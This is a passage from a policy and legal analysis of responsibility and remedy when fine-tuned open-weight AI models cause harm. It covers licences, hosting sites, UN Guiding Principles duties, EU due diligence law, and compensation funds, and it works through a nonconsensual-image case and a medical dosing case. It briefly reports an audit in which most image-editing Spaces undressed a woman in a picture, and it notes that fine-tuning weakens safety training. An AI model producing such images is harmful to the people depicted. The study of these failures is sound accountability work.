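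Even where the terms survive, they are hard to enforce. Typically only the rights holder or its agent can act on a breach, as Srikumar and colleagues note, so the classmate cannot use the developer's licence against the hobbyist. The developer could sue, but it would first have to find an anonymous person and then pay for a case that would bring it little or no money. Some terms are also vague or contradict each other. Özcan and colleagues cite Meta, whose models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it. Stricter terms can also drive people towards models with fewer conditions, including some with weaker safeguards.

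The licence is more useful as a reason for someone else to act. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* describes how Hugging Face removed models relating to the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in 2022 and 2023. The company attributed the request to the rights holder, and its staff cited a clause in the underlying project's licence. A developer whose licence bans sexual images of real people could make the same kind of request about the hobbyist's variant without having to find the hobbyist. The Xi case also shows that a licence can be used to suppress political satire as easily as abuse.

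### What hosts can do

Hosts can set rules for uploads and remove files. They also hold download counts and links from variants to their base models. A developer could use the links to search for variants that break its licence. Download counts show which harmful variants are popular enough to deal with first, but not what people did with them.

Written rules have achieved little without enforcement. Hugging Face's policy forbids content published without the explicit consent of the people it represents, yet Hawkins and colleagues found nearly 200 variants there that imitated real people, and none of their model cards mentioned consent. Civitai's rules at the time covered the pictures on its pages and not what a model could produce, so a variant could stay if its sample pictures were modest. Civitai had the information it needed to act, since *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025),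 a study of the site's data, could identify models of real people by a marker in Civitai's own records.

Civitai enforced its rules about children much better. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material, and the Oxford researchers found no models on the site designed to depict children realistically.

In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people, citing pressure from payment processors and new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Tensor.Art, a similar site, announced "temporary" restrictions on models of celebrities, also because of payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Payment processors seem to have affected these hosts more than the developers' licences did.

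The ban also moved part of the problem elsewhere. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users who wanted to preserve the banned models uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Hosts could make such re-uploading harder by sharing lists of the files they remove. Removal can also be inconsistent within a single site. In October 2026, Hugging Face took down one variant that its maker had openly marketed for cyberattacks but left similar ones in place, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The company did not answer questions about the difference.

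Srikumar and colleagues suggest that hosts might review a model's documentation before publishing the model. They warn that this would delay developers who release many small updates, and that a host that approves each upload may look more like a publisher than a neutral platform.

A host that runs models has more control than one that only stores them. Hugging Face's "Spaces" let people try a model in a web browser, so the host could filter the results or close a Space. In June 2026 AI Forensics prompted the nine models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture. Seven did so, according to Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*. The sample is small, but it covers the tools that visitors would see first. In AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design*, only 3% of the Spaces it audited showed any sign of checks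 on their output. A member of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) asked Hugging Face in a letter of 30 July how it had reviewed such tools before they became public.

Some variants never reach a public host. Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026), in *Policy or Community?*, interviewed 19 people in the United States who make image models independently. Twelve shared models in private groups on Discord, a chat service, and six of those shared them nowhere else. The makers generally supported rules against explicit harm but had no clear way to check whether a model was safe. They were also unsure how to divide responsibility among themselves, the developers of the models they started from and the people who used the results.

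### What open release makes possible

Most of the people Kang and colleagues interviewed had harmless aims. One was a hairdresser whose model produced Afro hair textures, and another was a physiotherapist who made teaching materials. They relied on published general models that they could adapt cheaply. Meditron, a medical version of Meta's Llama, and the start-up in the dosing case, whose idea was reasonable, also depended on such models. An open-weight model can also run entirely on a hospital's own computers, so patients' records need not go to an outside company.

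Published weights let outsiders check a developer's claims. According to Casper and colleagues, DeepSeek's release of its R1 model let independent researchers do safety research on a system close to the most advanced of its time. With a hosted model, outsiders can study only what the developer lets them reach, and the developer can change the model while they are studying it.

Open release also gives customers more choice in a market with few suppliers. Özcan and colleagues cite a study's projection that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national GDPs over the long run, but they concede that direct evidence on open-weight AI is scarce. Ordinary software may be a poor guide to the effects of open-weight AI, since a few large companies still train most of the general models. Lawmakers have still found the case for openness strong enough to exempt some open-source releases from certain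 duties.

Developers' inability to recall released weights can also benefit deployers. A clinic with its own copy of a model can keep the version it has tested for as long as it likes, whereas the developer of a hosted model can raise the price, change the model's behaviour or withdraw it. But the clinic then has to find and correct faults itself, or pay someone who can.

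## Who owes remedy when a fine-tuned open-weight model causes harm

By the time an altered model harms someone, the company that trained the original may have no control over it, and whoever altered it may be unknown. The Guiding Principles still give an answer for each party, although parts of it are open to dispute.

In the image case, an anonymous hobbyist fine-tunes an open-weight model to make sexual images of real people, which the model's licence bans, and uploads the fine-tuned model to a hosting site. A paid app runs that model, and a user makes a sexual image of a classmate.

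In the dosing case, a start-up fine-tunes an open-weight language model and unintentionally makes it less cautious. A clinic deploys the product, and a patient there follows a wrong dose and is injured.

Who owes remedy depends partly on how careful the original developers were, which these facts don't establish. This section assumes for now that both were reasonably careful. The image developer kept sexual pictures out of its training data, and its tests before release suggested that adding the ability to make them would take real skill. The language model's developer published a warning that fine-tuning can make the model less cautious about medicines.

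### What each party owes

In the image case, the app's provider both built the app and runs it, so there is no separate deployer.

| Party | Involvement | Duty under the Guiding Principles | Remedy it could deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Caused the harm | None, as a private person. Criminal and civil law still apply | Delete the picture, say who received it, apologise, pay damages |
| App's provider | Contributed, heavily | Stop running the model and provide remedy | Trace the account, delete stored copies, block further pictures, pay compensation |
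| Hobbyist (modifier) | Would count as contributing | None, unless the hobbyist trades as a business | Withdraw the file and say where else it went. Probably little money |
| Host | Linked, then contributing once it knows or should know what the file is for | Use leverage, and help with remedy once it is contributing | Remove the file, block re-uploads, keep the uploader's records for the police |
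| Model developer | Linked | Use leverage. Remedy is voluntary | Invoke the licence against the host and the app. It cannot recall copies |

In the dosing case, the start-up is both the modifier and the application builder.

| Party | Involvement | Duty under the Guiding Principles | Remedy it could deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | Contributed, more than anyone else | Correct or withdraw the product and provide remedy | Explain the error, warn other clinics, pay compensation if it has the money |
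| Clinic (deployer) | Contributed if doses reached patients without a qualified check, otherwise probably linked | Remedy for its share, or leverage on the start-up | Treatment, records, an apology, a search for other affected patients |
| Model developer | Linked | Press the start-up to answer the complaint | Help to find the fault, warn others who fine-tune the model |
| Host of the original model, if there was one | Linked at most | Very little | Pass new warnings to people who download the model |
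| User | A nurse acts for the clinic. A patient who typed the question is the person harmed | None | None |

The app's provider has the weakest defence of any company here. It chose a model that somebody had altered specifically to make sexual images of real people, and it charges for the results. The hobbyist's conduct was at least as bad, but the corporate responsibility to respect human rights does not extend to private individuals.

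The host's responsibility depends on what it could see. It has little reason to suspect a variant with a neutral name and harmless sample pictures. If the listing advertises an abusive purpose or someone complains, the host knows enough to act, and leaving the file up makes further abuse more likely.

In the dosing case, the start-up did not cause the injury alone, because the clinic gave the patient access to the product. Had the start-up sold directly to patients, it would have built and run the whole system and would be better described as having caused the harm. The start-up's involvement does not excuse the clinic's. BSR notes that some deployers refuse to spend money on safety because they believe the upstream developers bear that responsibility. The OECD rejects this reasoning in general terms, saying that each company should do its part and not shift its responsibility to others.

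The parties that owe the most are not always the ones best able to help. The start-up owes the patient more than anyone else does but may have no money. The host may at first owe the classmate no remedy, yet it could protect many other people with almost no effort by taking down the variant.

### Whether a download creates a business relationship

The commentary to Principle 13 defines a company's business relationships to include those with business partners, entities in its value chain, and any other entity directly linked to its products. That definition covers the start-up, as do the revised OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises. A developer that gives its model away also remains in scope, because the OECD counts distributing open-source software as deploying a system.

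The objection to treating a download as a business relationship is that a relationship normally needs two parties who know of each other. A novelist has no business relationship with everybody who borrows the novel from a library. If downloading is enough, the developer of a popular model has business relationships with millions of people it could never investigate, and the term no longer distinguishes these relationships from any other connection.

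The objection has some force, but it concerns how much a developer can do about each relationship. A developer can focus on the riskiest areas without knowing who downloaded its model. The image developer, for example, knows that some people will want to make sexual images with its model, so it can search the main hosts for variants built for that purpose.

It is less clear whether the hobbyist counts as one of the developer's business relationships. BSR includes users in a company's business relationships, which might cover the hobbyist, but reading "entity" to mean an organisation would exclude them. The answer does not matter in the image case, because the altered model reached the user through the app. The app's provider is a business in the developer's value chain, running a product made from the developer's weights, so the developer is linked to the harm through the provider.

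If the user instead ran the variant on a laptop at home, everyone after the developer, except the host, would be a private person. On the narrow reading, the developer might then fall into the category BSR calls "not linked", in which a company need not act at all. That would be odd, since the developer's product made the picture in both cases. BSR's reading avoids this result and seems better for products that companies release to the general public.

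Whether the developer has a business relationship with the hobbyist matters much less than the attention it attracts would suggest, because only linkage requires such a relationship. A developer that contributed to the classmate's harm by releasing the model cannot defend itself by saying that the hobbyist was a stranger. If the developer is only linked to the harm, establishing a business relationship means that it ought to complain to the app's provider, not that it owes the classmate a remedy.

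### When releasing a model counts as contributing

One reason to treat release as a contribution to the harm is that the misuse was predictable. According to BSR, the number of apps advertising the ability to "undress" women rose sharply after companies released open-source image models. A developer that releases such a model today knows this history and knows that it cannot take the model back.

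Foreseeability alone is too broad a test, however, as the ultrasound scanner example showed. Something else must connect the developer to the harm. The most plausible candidates are how much easier the model's release made it to cause the harm and whether the developer skipped precautions that would have helped.

Developers usually answer the point about ease by saying that the hobbyist would have used another model. Suppose five equally capable image models are already public when a sixth appears. The sixth adds almost nothing to the total amount of abuse, so its developer denies having contributed. But the other five developers can now make the same argument, which would mean that no developer contributed to the picture of the classmate.

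Comparing a model with those already available helps a government or developer decide whether a release should go ahead, because it shows what the release would add to what people can already get. Remedy concerns a harm that has already happened with a particular model. A developer cannot avoid owing remedy by showing that the hobbyist could have used another model, just as a dealer who buys a stolen bicycle cannot avoid returning it by showing that another dealer would have bought it. The availability of other models may still reduce the developer's share. A company whose model was unusually good at reproducing real faces gave the hobbyist more help than a company whose model was one of many that could do this equally well.

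Precautions before release matter more for open models, because the developer can do little afterwards. Srikumar and colleagues report a suggestion that developers should hold open models to a higher standard than proprietary ones when evaluating the risk of abuse. A developer has contributed to the harm if it skipped a feasible precaution that would have made the misuse noticeably harder.

Tests are a precaution only if the developer acts on the results. If the image developer's tests had shown that an amateur could, in an afternoon, add the ability to make sexual images, and it released the model anyway, it would be in a worse position than the tables assume, because it knew how little its other safeguards would help. A rule that treated the test itself as a defence would wrongly protect this developer. But if only developers that test could be held to have known of the risk, developers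 would have a reason not to test. The "should have known" standard addresses this second problem by treating a developer that avoided the test as if it had seen the result.

In the dosing case, the predictable event was an accident. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data unintentionally weakened models' safety training. Both the developer and the start-up should have known this by the time the start-up trained its product. The developer's warning matters a lot here because the start-up wants a safe product and can run a test. A similar warning would be useless against the hobbyist, who altered the model to get the harmful result. Srikumar and colleagues similarly distinguish reckless use, which comes from poor information, from deliberate misuse.

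### How the developer's position changes

Suppose the image developer trained its model on whatever pictures it could collect, including pornography, and released the model without testing it. The licence is then the developer's only precaution, and a hobbyist willing to ignore the licence has little left to do to make the variant. The developer has contributed to the harm and owes the classmate a share of the remedy, which in practice means money and help getting the picture and the variant removed.

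Removing the warning matters less in the dosing case, because the risk was public knowledge and a company making medical software should have tested for it even without a warning. The original developer would be slightly closer to having contributed to the harm. It would be much closer if it had known of a specific weakness, such as a tendency to understate the danger of high doses for children, and had not disclosed it.

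Suppose a victims' charity writes to the image developer in March with a link to the hobbyist's variant. The developer does nothing, although an email asking the host to enforce the licence would have taken ten minutes. In June the user makes the picture of the classmate.

Whether the developer contributed to that picture depends on when the app's provider obtained the variant. If the provider downloaded it in April, prompt removal might well have kept it out of the app, so the developer's inaction made the harm more likely. If the provider had it by February, removal would have come too late to stop the app. The developer's failure was just as bad in that case, but it affected this classmate much less, unless the developer could also have used the licence against the app. People whose pictures were made with copies downloaded later would have a stronger claim.

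The same reasoning applies to medicine. If doctors had reported in March that medical versions of the language model recommended dangerous doses, the developer could have published a correction. A start-up that trained its product in May would have had that warning.

If the app's provider pays the image developer a share of its revenue for a commercial licence, the two clearly have a business relationship. The developer can ask what the app does and can end the licence if it objects.

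Earning money is not itself part of the test for contribution, so a developer that charged a flat fee to a provider that lied about its app might be only linked to the harm. Taking a share of revenue is more serious, because the developer gains from each abusive picture and has strong reason to find out what customers are paying for. If it knows they are paying for abusive pictures and keeps taking the money, it has contributed to the harm.

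The developer might instead rent out the computers on which the app runs the altered model. It could then switch the service off, a power developers normally give up when they release weights openly. Its decision to publish the weights would matter less than its decision to keep supplying the computers after learning what they were running.

### If the modifier is anonymous, penniless or a private person

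The OECD expects a company that contributed to a harm to remedy its own contribution. This works well when every contributor can pay. Suppose the patient's losses come to €100,000, and a fair division puts 70% on the start-up and 30% on the clinic. If the start-up has gone bankrupt, the patient receives only €30,000, even though the clinic has done what the OECD expects. Courts in some countries avoid this by letting a victim recover the full sum from any one wrongdoer, but the Guiding Principles contain no such rule.

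The clinic's share should be larger than 30% if it bought medical software from a company with no money and no insurance, without asking about either. By choosing to do so, the clinic helped to create the situation in which the patient could not recover the missing €70,000. This is a better argument for increasing the clinic's share than the argument that remedy aims to restore the patient. Making the clinic cover the shortfall for that reason alone would conflict with the principle that companies should not shift their responsibility to others.

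The argument is stronger against the app's provider in the image case. A company that takes a model from an anonymous account knows that nobody else will take responsibility for it. The provider accepted that risk for profit, so it cannot reasonably ask to owe the classmate less because the hobbyist contributed to the harm. It should treat the altered model as its own product.

The host also chose to allow anonymous uploads. There are good reasons to allow them, since a person who makes a model for political satire may need protection from a government. But a host could keep everyone publicly anonymous and still privately verify the identity of people who upload models of real individuals. Technical tracing cannot fully replace this check. Srikumar and colleagues list digital "fingerprints" for released models and watermarks in their outputs among the possible safeguards. These might show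 which model a picture came from, but they would not reveal who altered the model.

A modifier that cannot pay compensation can still provide part of the remedy. The bankrupt start-up has test records that could explain the injury and a customer list that could be used to warn the other clinics. Both may disappear when the company closes, so the clinic's contract should require the start-up to hand them over if it fails.

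If the hobbyist is a private person, the classmate has no claim on them based on corporate responsibility under the Principles. This gap is narrow because criminal and civil law still apply.

### Whether responsibility should follow control

Many defenders of open release would put responsibility on whoever controls a model when it does harm. Dries Buytaert, founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, makes a careful version of this argument in *Responsibility follows control* (2026). He would hold model creators responsible for testing and release, distributors for the origin and integrity of files, product builders for permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse.

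Buytaert's main illustration is his own project, Drupal. Anyone can copy Drupal's code and use it to run a fraudulent website. The project is not responsible for the fraud, but it is responsible for how it handles reported security flaws. Its security team keeps a report private while preparing a fix, then publishes the fix and tells site owners to upgrade. An AI developer could handle reports about dangerous variants similarly.

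The argument is attractive partly because it seems unfair to demand that a company prevent something it cannot. Rules aimed at the party in control also do the most to prevent further harm, because the app's provider can switch off the altered model today and the developer cannot. Buytaert adds that rules only the largest laboratories can meet would protect those laboratories from competition and might not make anyone safer.

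A developer's lack of control after release does not move all responsibility downstream. Buytaert does not go so far as to claim that it does, and his own examples show why. He points out that in many American states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. The bar had no control over the customer's driving, but it chose to serve the drink when it could see the danger.

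A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot monitor how people use them. It therefore has a better excuse than a developer that noticed a particular danger and supplied the model anyway. But it chose to give up monitoring and control when it released the weights, so the loss of control cannot be a complete defence.

Buytaert calls irreversibility the strongest argument for restricting a release, and accepts that release could be the last moment at which anyone has meaningful control. He would still block a release only if the model made mass-casualty or comparable harm much easier and blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met that standard, though he thought one eventually would. His definition of catastrophe excludes ordinary fraud and abuse, so the image case could not justify a ban under his test.

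That does not rule out a duty to share in the remedy, which is a much lighter burden than a ban. Those who favour the duty argue that openness gives the developer a better reputation and a community that improves its model, while people like the classmate bear some of the harm. The developer may also be the only party in the chain that has money and can be found.

The best argument against making the original developers pay because they are rich is that universities and small firms release models too. Many would stop if they could face a claim over every picture made with an altered copy, and the hairdressers and physiotherapists who adapt their models would lose them. Wealth is also a poor reason to hold a company responsible for remedy. Ruggie refused, with good reason, to base corporate responsibility on capacity.

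It seems fairest to hold the developer of an open-weight model responsible for its care before release and its response to warnings afterwards, but not for every harm done with a copy. The classmate would have a claim against a developer that trained on pornography and never tested its model, but probably not against the careful developer in the table. Although this protects victims less than they would want, it gives developers a much stronger reason to take precautions than a duty to pay regardless of care would.

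### Putting the main burden on the modifier

Leyi Zhang goes further in moving responsibility to the party that altered the model. Zhang's central claim in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning* (2026) is that lawyers wrongly treat fine-tuning as ordinary use. Zhang argues that fine-tuning changes the limits of a model's behaviour, its risks and its suitability for a given purpose ("capability reconfiguration"), whereas ordinary use draws on abilities the model already has.

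Zhang builds a liability framework on that idea, with five elements. Applied to the dosing case, they would work roughly as follows:

- Responsibility depends on the ability to control, and the start-up controlled the fine-tuning.
- The duty of care lasts through the whole fine-tuning process, so one test at the start is not enough.
- The start-up answers separately for the data it trained on.
- An objective standard decides which new abilities were foreseeable, so the start-up cannot plead that it never expected the change.
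- The start-up must disclose risks and keep records, which would help the patient to prove what happened.

Findings reported by Williams and colleagues suggest that a modifier can change a model a great deal without much money. In one study of inexpensive techniques for improving trained models, most techniques raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and many were equivalent to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

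That low cost is also the main weakness of making the modifier the principal bearer of responsibility, because the party with the greatest responsibility will often be the one least able to pay. In the image case, nobody can find the hobbyist, and if the hobbyist's responsibility displaced everyone else's, the classmate would get nothing. Other parties should therefore remain responsible, and the app's provider in particular should not be able to avoid responsibility by pointing to the person who did the fine-tuning.

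Modifications also differ in degree. Some modifiers change a chatbot's tone or compress a model so that it runs on a phone, and making them answer for everything the model does would be excessive. Responsibility is even harder to assign when several people have altered a model in turn. If five people have, the fifth may have introduced the fault or exposed one that the second introduced. Zhang names fragmented liability as one of four risks that fine-tuning creates, alongside compounding bias, abilities that spill over and models that do not suit their deployment. Record-keeping would help with the fragmentation, provided each modifier passed its records on.

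Regulators could act before any harm occurs. Williams and colleagues, focusing on the EU and the UK, compare regulating those who modify models, requiring the original developers to reduce the risks of modification, and taking lighter measures such as issuing voluntary guidance or clarifying existing liability law.

Rules that apply directly to modifiers reach the party that made the dangerous change. They might require a modifier to test for new dangerous abilities or report incidents. But modifiers range from individuals to multinationals, and Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models alone grew from over 1,000 customer organisations to over 18,000 during 2023. Williams and colleagues would ideally regulate a modifier only if it has probably raised risk to an unacceptable level and regulating it as well as the developer would meaningfully reduce that risk.

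Choosing the criteria is difficult. A threshold based on the amount of computation used would be easy to apply, but it would probably miss both the hobbyist and the start-up, whose changes were dangerous because of their purpose and data. A general criterion, such as having reason to believe that the change creates unacceptable risk, would catch the hobbyist but might miss the start-up, which did not realise it had made the model less cautious, unless regulators also considered what the start-up should have known.

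Regulating through developers is simpler, since they are fewer and better resourced than modifiers. A regulator could require safeguards that survive fine-tuning, or limits on the modifications a developer allows. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this would not cover every risk and could leave the regulator unable to step in when a developer's safeguards fail. It might also make developers too restrictive. They recommend voluntary guidance for both groups and some requirements for developers, with targeted rules for modifiers in reserve.

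They also found verified examples of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce", and suggested that this may be because causation is hard to prove. The scarcity is a reason for caution about broad rules, but it is weak evidence about sexual images, where researchers have since counted thousands of model variants made to imitate real people. Regulation would help the patient and the classmate mainly by creating records and identifiable companies, because fines go to the regulator and would not cover costs such as medical bills.

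### Insurance and compensation funds

Insurance suits the dosing case well because the injury was an accident, and liability insurance exists largely to pay for accidents when the responsible company cannot. The clinic could refuse to buy medical software from an uninsured supplier. The start-up's investors, whom the OECD regards as often able to influence a young company, could make cover a condition of funding. An insurer would probably want to see dosing tests before setting a price, and those tests might have revealed the fault before any patient used the product.

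Insurance is a poor fit for the image case. Insurers generally do not cover deliberate wrongdoing, and an anonymous hobbyist will not buy a policy. A reputable app might be covered if its filter failed, but the provider in this case built its business on the altered model.

A compensation fund could fill that gap. In the UK, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which motor insurers fund, compensates people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers. A fund for AI could do the same for people harmed by the start-up without insurance or the hobbyist who cannot be traced. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider compulsory insurance for robots, backed by a fund for damage that no policy covered.

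The comparison with motor insurance fails on the question of who should pay in. Almost every lawful driver has insurance, so a levy on motor insurers spreads the cost across the people who create the risk. Nobody has to insure an AI model before publishing it. A levy based on downloads would charge developers more for popular models, however safe those models were, and would be hard to collect from a university that gives its model away. A levy on the revenue of large developers, hosts and apps would be easier to collect, although some of those companies would have done nothing wrong.

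The fund need not be expensive. Paying €5,000 each to 2,000 people a year would cost €10 million, which is 0.05% of the revenue of an industry earning €20 billion. The total could be many times higher, particularly if the fund covered serious medical injuries, and nobody has a reliable count of how many people would qualify.

The classmate might also be unable to prove that the picture came from an AI model and not from ordinary editing software. The fund could pay either way, since the harm is the same, but AI companies would then object to paying for harm done with other tools. Money would not remove the picture, so a fund for image abuse would also need staff who could get copies taken down quickly. For many victims, that service might be worth more than the payment.

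The most serious objection to a fund is that it would let careless companies pass their costs to careful ones. The fund can limit this by paying the victim first and then recovering the money from any company that contributed to the harm. It could also charge more to companies whose products generate repeated claims. Under the Guiding Principles, paying the levy should not end a contributing company's own duty. The app's provider would still have to stop running the model and help the classmate. A developer that is only linked to the harm could help by paying into the fund without admitting that it contributed.

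## What governments must do

A compensation fund would require a law, because no AI company can oblige its competitors to pay in. Governments also have powers that the companies in the image and dosing cases lack. Police can obtain a customer's details from an app, and a court can order a company to pay. Principles 1 to 10 set out how states should use such powers to protect people from abuse by business.

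### The duty to protect

Under Principle 1, states must take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress human rights abuse. In the image case, a state might try to prevent abuse by banning apps that make sexual images of real people. To investigate, police need to be able to get the app's payment records and the host's records of the upload. The state could punish the abuse by fining the app's provider and prosecuting the user, and a court could provide redress by ordering that the picture be deleted and the classmate compensated.

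Governments can generally choose which steps to take, but under the United Nations commentary they should consider the full range. A country with no specific law on AI images does not automatically breach its duty, but it probably would if its police and courts had no other way to help the classmate.

Under Principle 3, States should also enforce existing laws and check them periodically for gaps. According to the commentary, weak enforcement is often a significant gap in itself. Much of the law that matters for AI, such as discrimination, privacy and medical product law, is older than the technology. Portugal amended its Labour Code in 2023 to protect workers from discrimination in decisions based on algorithms. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights cites this amendment to show that labour law applies to AI at work.

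The commentary on the Guiding Principles recommends a "smart mix" of measures, national and international, mandatory and voluntary. For medical chatbots, a government might require dosing tests by law, publish voluntary guidance on how to run the tests, and let courts give some weight to what a company has publicly reported about its risks.

The classmate, the app's provider and the host may be in three different countries, which complicates all of this. Human rights law does not generally require a state to regulate what its companies do abroad, but it generally allows this if the state has a recognised basis for jurisdiction. Under Principle 2, states should at least make clear that they expect companies based in their territory to respect human rights throughout their operations. Often only the provider's home government can easily take action against the company's directors and bank accounts.

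Principles 7 to 10 cover situations in which other interests conflict with protecting human rights. A government should deny public support to a company that is involved in gross abuses in a conflict zone and refuses to cooperate. It should make sure the ministry promoting the AI industry knows the state's human rights obligations. It should avoid investment treaties that would expose it to arbitration for banning a harmful product, and meet its obligations when acting through international institutions.

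### When the state owns, buys or runs the system

Under the Principles, a state should do more when it has close ties to a business. Under Principle 4, it should take additional steps with companies that it owns or substantially supports, for example through export credit, and require due diligence where appropriate. Under Principle 5, it keeps its human rights obligations when it hires a company to provide public services. Under Principle 6, it should promote respect for human rights when making ordinary purchases, including through contract terms.

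If the clinic in the dosing case belongs to a public health service, the state has to respect the patient's rights in its own conduct as well as protect the patient from the start-up. If a private clinic treats patients under a government contract, the government should write its expectations into that contract and keep enough oversight to notice a dangerous product. One reason for being stricter with public services is that people usually cannot choose another provider.

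The Working Group found in 2025 that states, like businesses, often know little about the AI they use. Public buyers depend on a few large suppliers and can become locked in to one of them. They also know less about the systems than the sellers do and have little time to question sales claims. Governments often disclose their low-risk uses of AI but reveal little or nothing about its use in defence and intelligence. Some governments are trying to buy more carefully. Chile's standard tender language includes requests for statistical measures of fairness and an analysis of bias, and Rwanda plans to train its procurement staff.

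States have mostly examined the harm from their own systems after it happened. The best-known case is System Risk Indication (SyRI), a Dutch government tool that combined personal data from different agencies to flag people for possible benefit fraud. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind it violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the tool worked. The Working Group's lessons learned include two later measures, an impact assessment for algorithms and a public Algorithm Register for government organisations, which opened in 2022.

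A register would have told Dutch residents that SyRI existed, but not whether it had flagged them or why. Registers are probably most useful to journalists and campaigners, who can challenge a system on behalf of people who don't know it affects them. Several other governments and cities have created registers or are creating them. The Working Group welcomes registers but wants them to cover private companies too. It also wants explanations that affected people can understand.

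Governments have also failed in other ways. Nigeria's register for Covid-19 cash payments used automated criteria, such as owning a mobile phone and having a bank account, that may have excluded some of the people who most needed the money. In 2022, Denmark's data protection authority suspended the use of Google's laptops and software in Helsingør's primary schools because the municipality had not dealt with the risk of pupils' data passing to Google. The Danish case is more encouraging because a regulator was willing to stop another public body.

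The Working Group wants states to prohibit AI systems that cannot comply with human rights, including those used for mass surveillance, predictive policing, social scoring and real-time remote facial recognition.

### The Council of Europe's convention on AI

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention is the first binding international treaty on AI and human rights. It applies to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, so it would cover a system like SyRI and a contractor hired to run it. Its exemptions include national security and defence.

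Under Article 14, states must provide accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations that result from AI, to the extent that their existing international obligations require such remedies. They must also ensure that people can complain to a competent authority, and that those affected can get enough information to contest a decision that an AI system made or substantially shaped. In a public hospital, this should help the patient in the dosing case find out what the software recommended.

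The convention is much weaker on private companies that are not acting for a state. Governments must address the risks from these companies, but each can either apply the convention's principles and obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures". According to the declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, Norway will apply the principles and obligations to private companies, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine has opted for other measures. The Working Group calls this discretion a gap in protection. The gap is large for the classmate, because every company in the image case is private.

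The convention did not bind anyone as of late 2026. The Dutch database listed 21 signatories in October, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026. According to the Council of Europe, entry into force requires five ratifications, at least three of them by its own member states. The EU is not a member state, so the convention still needs four more ratifications, including at least three from member states. Even if all four came in December 2026, the convention would not take effect until April 2027.

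### How due diligence became law and then shrank

Due diligence was a voluntary standard in 2011. France made a version of it compulsory for its largest companies in 2017, and Germany passed its own law in 2021. The EU followed in June 2024 with the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, which obliges member states to impose due diligence on large companies. One reason given in the recitals, published by the Council of the European Union, is that the spread of national laws had left companies in the same market facing different rules.

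The EU then postponed the directive in April 2025 and narrowed it in February 2026 through *Directive (EU) 2026/470 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

| | As adopted in 2024 | After the 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | Over 1,000 employees and €450 million turnover worldwide | Over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion turnover worldwide |
| Non-EU companies covered | Over €450 million turnover in the EU | Over €1.5 billion turnover in the EU |
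| Liability to victims | An EU-wide rule | Left to national law |
| Maximum fine | At least 5% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Deadline for national laws | July 2026 | July 2028 |
| Companies must comply | In stages from July 2027 | From 26 July 2029 |

The revision reduced the directive's scope by about 70%. The research group SOMO counts 2,907 companies that are still covered, in 1,447 corporate groups, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. A third of the groups have their headquarters outside the EU.

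### Which AI companies the directive would reach

A non-EU company has to meet only the turnover threshold, because the EU thought it too hard to count employees consistently abroad. An American laboratory with €20 billion in revenue would be covered if slightly more than 7.5% of it came from the EU, however few people it employed. A French laboratory with 2,000 staff would not be covered on its own, whatever its revenue. The directive will therefore cover the large technology groups that develop models and any non-EU laboratory with enough EU sales. It will not cover smaller hosts or most European AI companies, including the start-up and, most likely, the app's provider.

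A covered company's duties extend mainly to its suppliers. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (consolidated text, 2026) requires a company to examine its own operations, its subsidiaries and the partners that help produce its goods or services. A large model developer would have to look at the conditions of the people who label its training data, and a hospital group above the threshold would have to consider the start-up that developed its medication software.

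Downstream, the directive covers only partners that distribute, transport or store a company's product for it. It does not cover customers' use of the product or business partners who receive the company's services. So even a very large image developer would have no duty to examine what the app does with its model. A host that distributes the original model for the developer might count, if weights are a "product", but the host does not distribute the hobbyist's variant for the developer.

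A victim's lawyer could argue that the developer's decision to release an untested model was part of its "own operations", much as the UN human rights office treated a bank's decisions about its clients as the bank's own activities. The directive partly supports this argument, because its definition of stakeholders includes people directly affected by a company's products. But a court may well reject it, because if every sale counted as the seller's own operations, the limit on downstream activities would have almost no effect.

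This limit departs sharply from the Guiding Principles. The UN's B-Tech project called for AI regulation that covers both supply chains and end uses, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *B-Tech calls for rights-respecting governance and responsible business conduct surrounding artificial intelligence* (2023). In both the image and dosing cases, the harm happens during end use.

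The revision also weakened victims' access to compensation. It deleted a rule that, according to EAPIL's *EP's First Reading on the Proposal* (2025), defined for the whole EU when a company was liable for intentional or negligent breaches of its due diligence duties. Liability now depends on each country's law. If a national court holds a company liable, the victim must still be able to get full compensation.

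The EU also dropped two procedural protections. Member states no longer have to let trade unions or campaign groups bring claims for victims under the directive, although national law may allow it. They also no longer have to apply their own liability rules when foreign law governs the claim. As a result, a claim by a data labeller in Kenya against a European company might depend entirely on Kenyan law.

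Member states may write stricter due diligence rules for specific products, services or situations, but not for due diligence in general or for a whole sector. For example, a country could impose stricter rules on apps that generate images of real people, but probably not on the AI industry as a whole.

### Compulsory duties or voluntary standards

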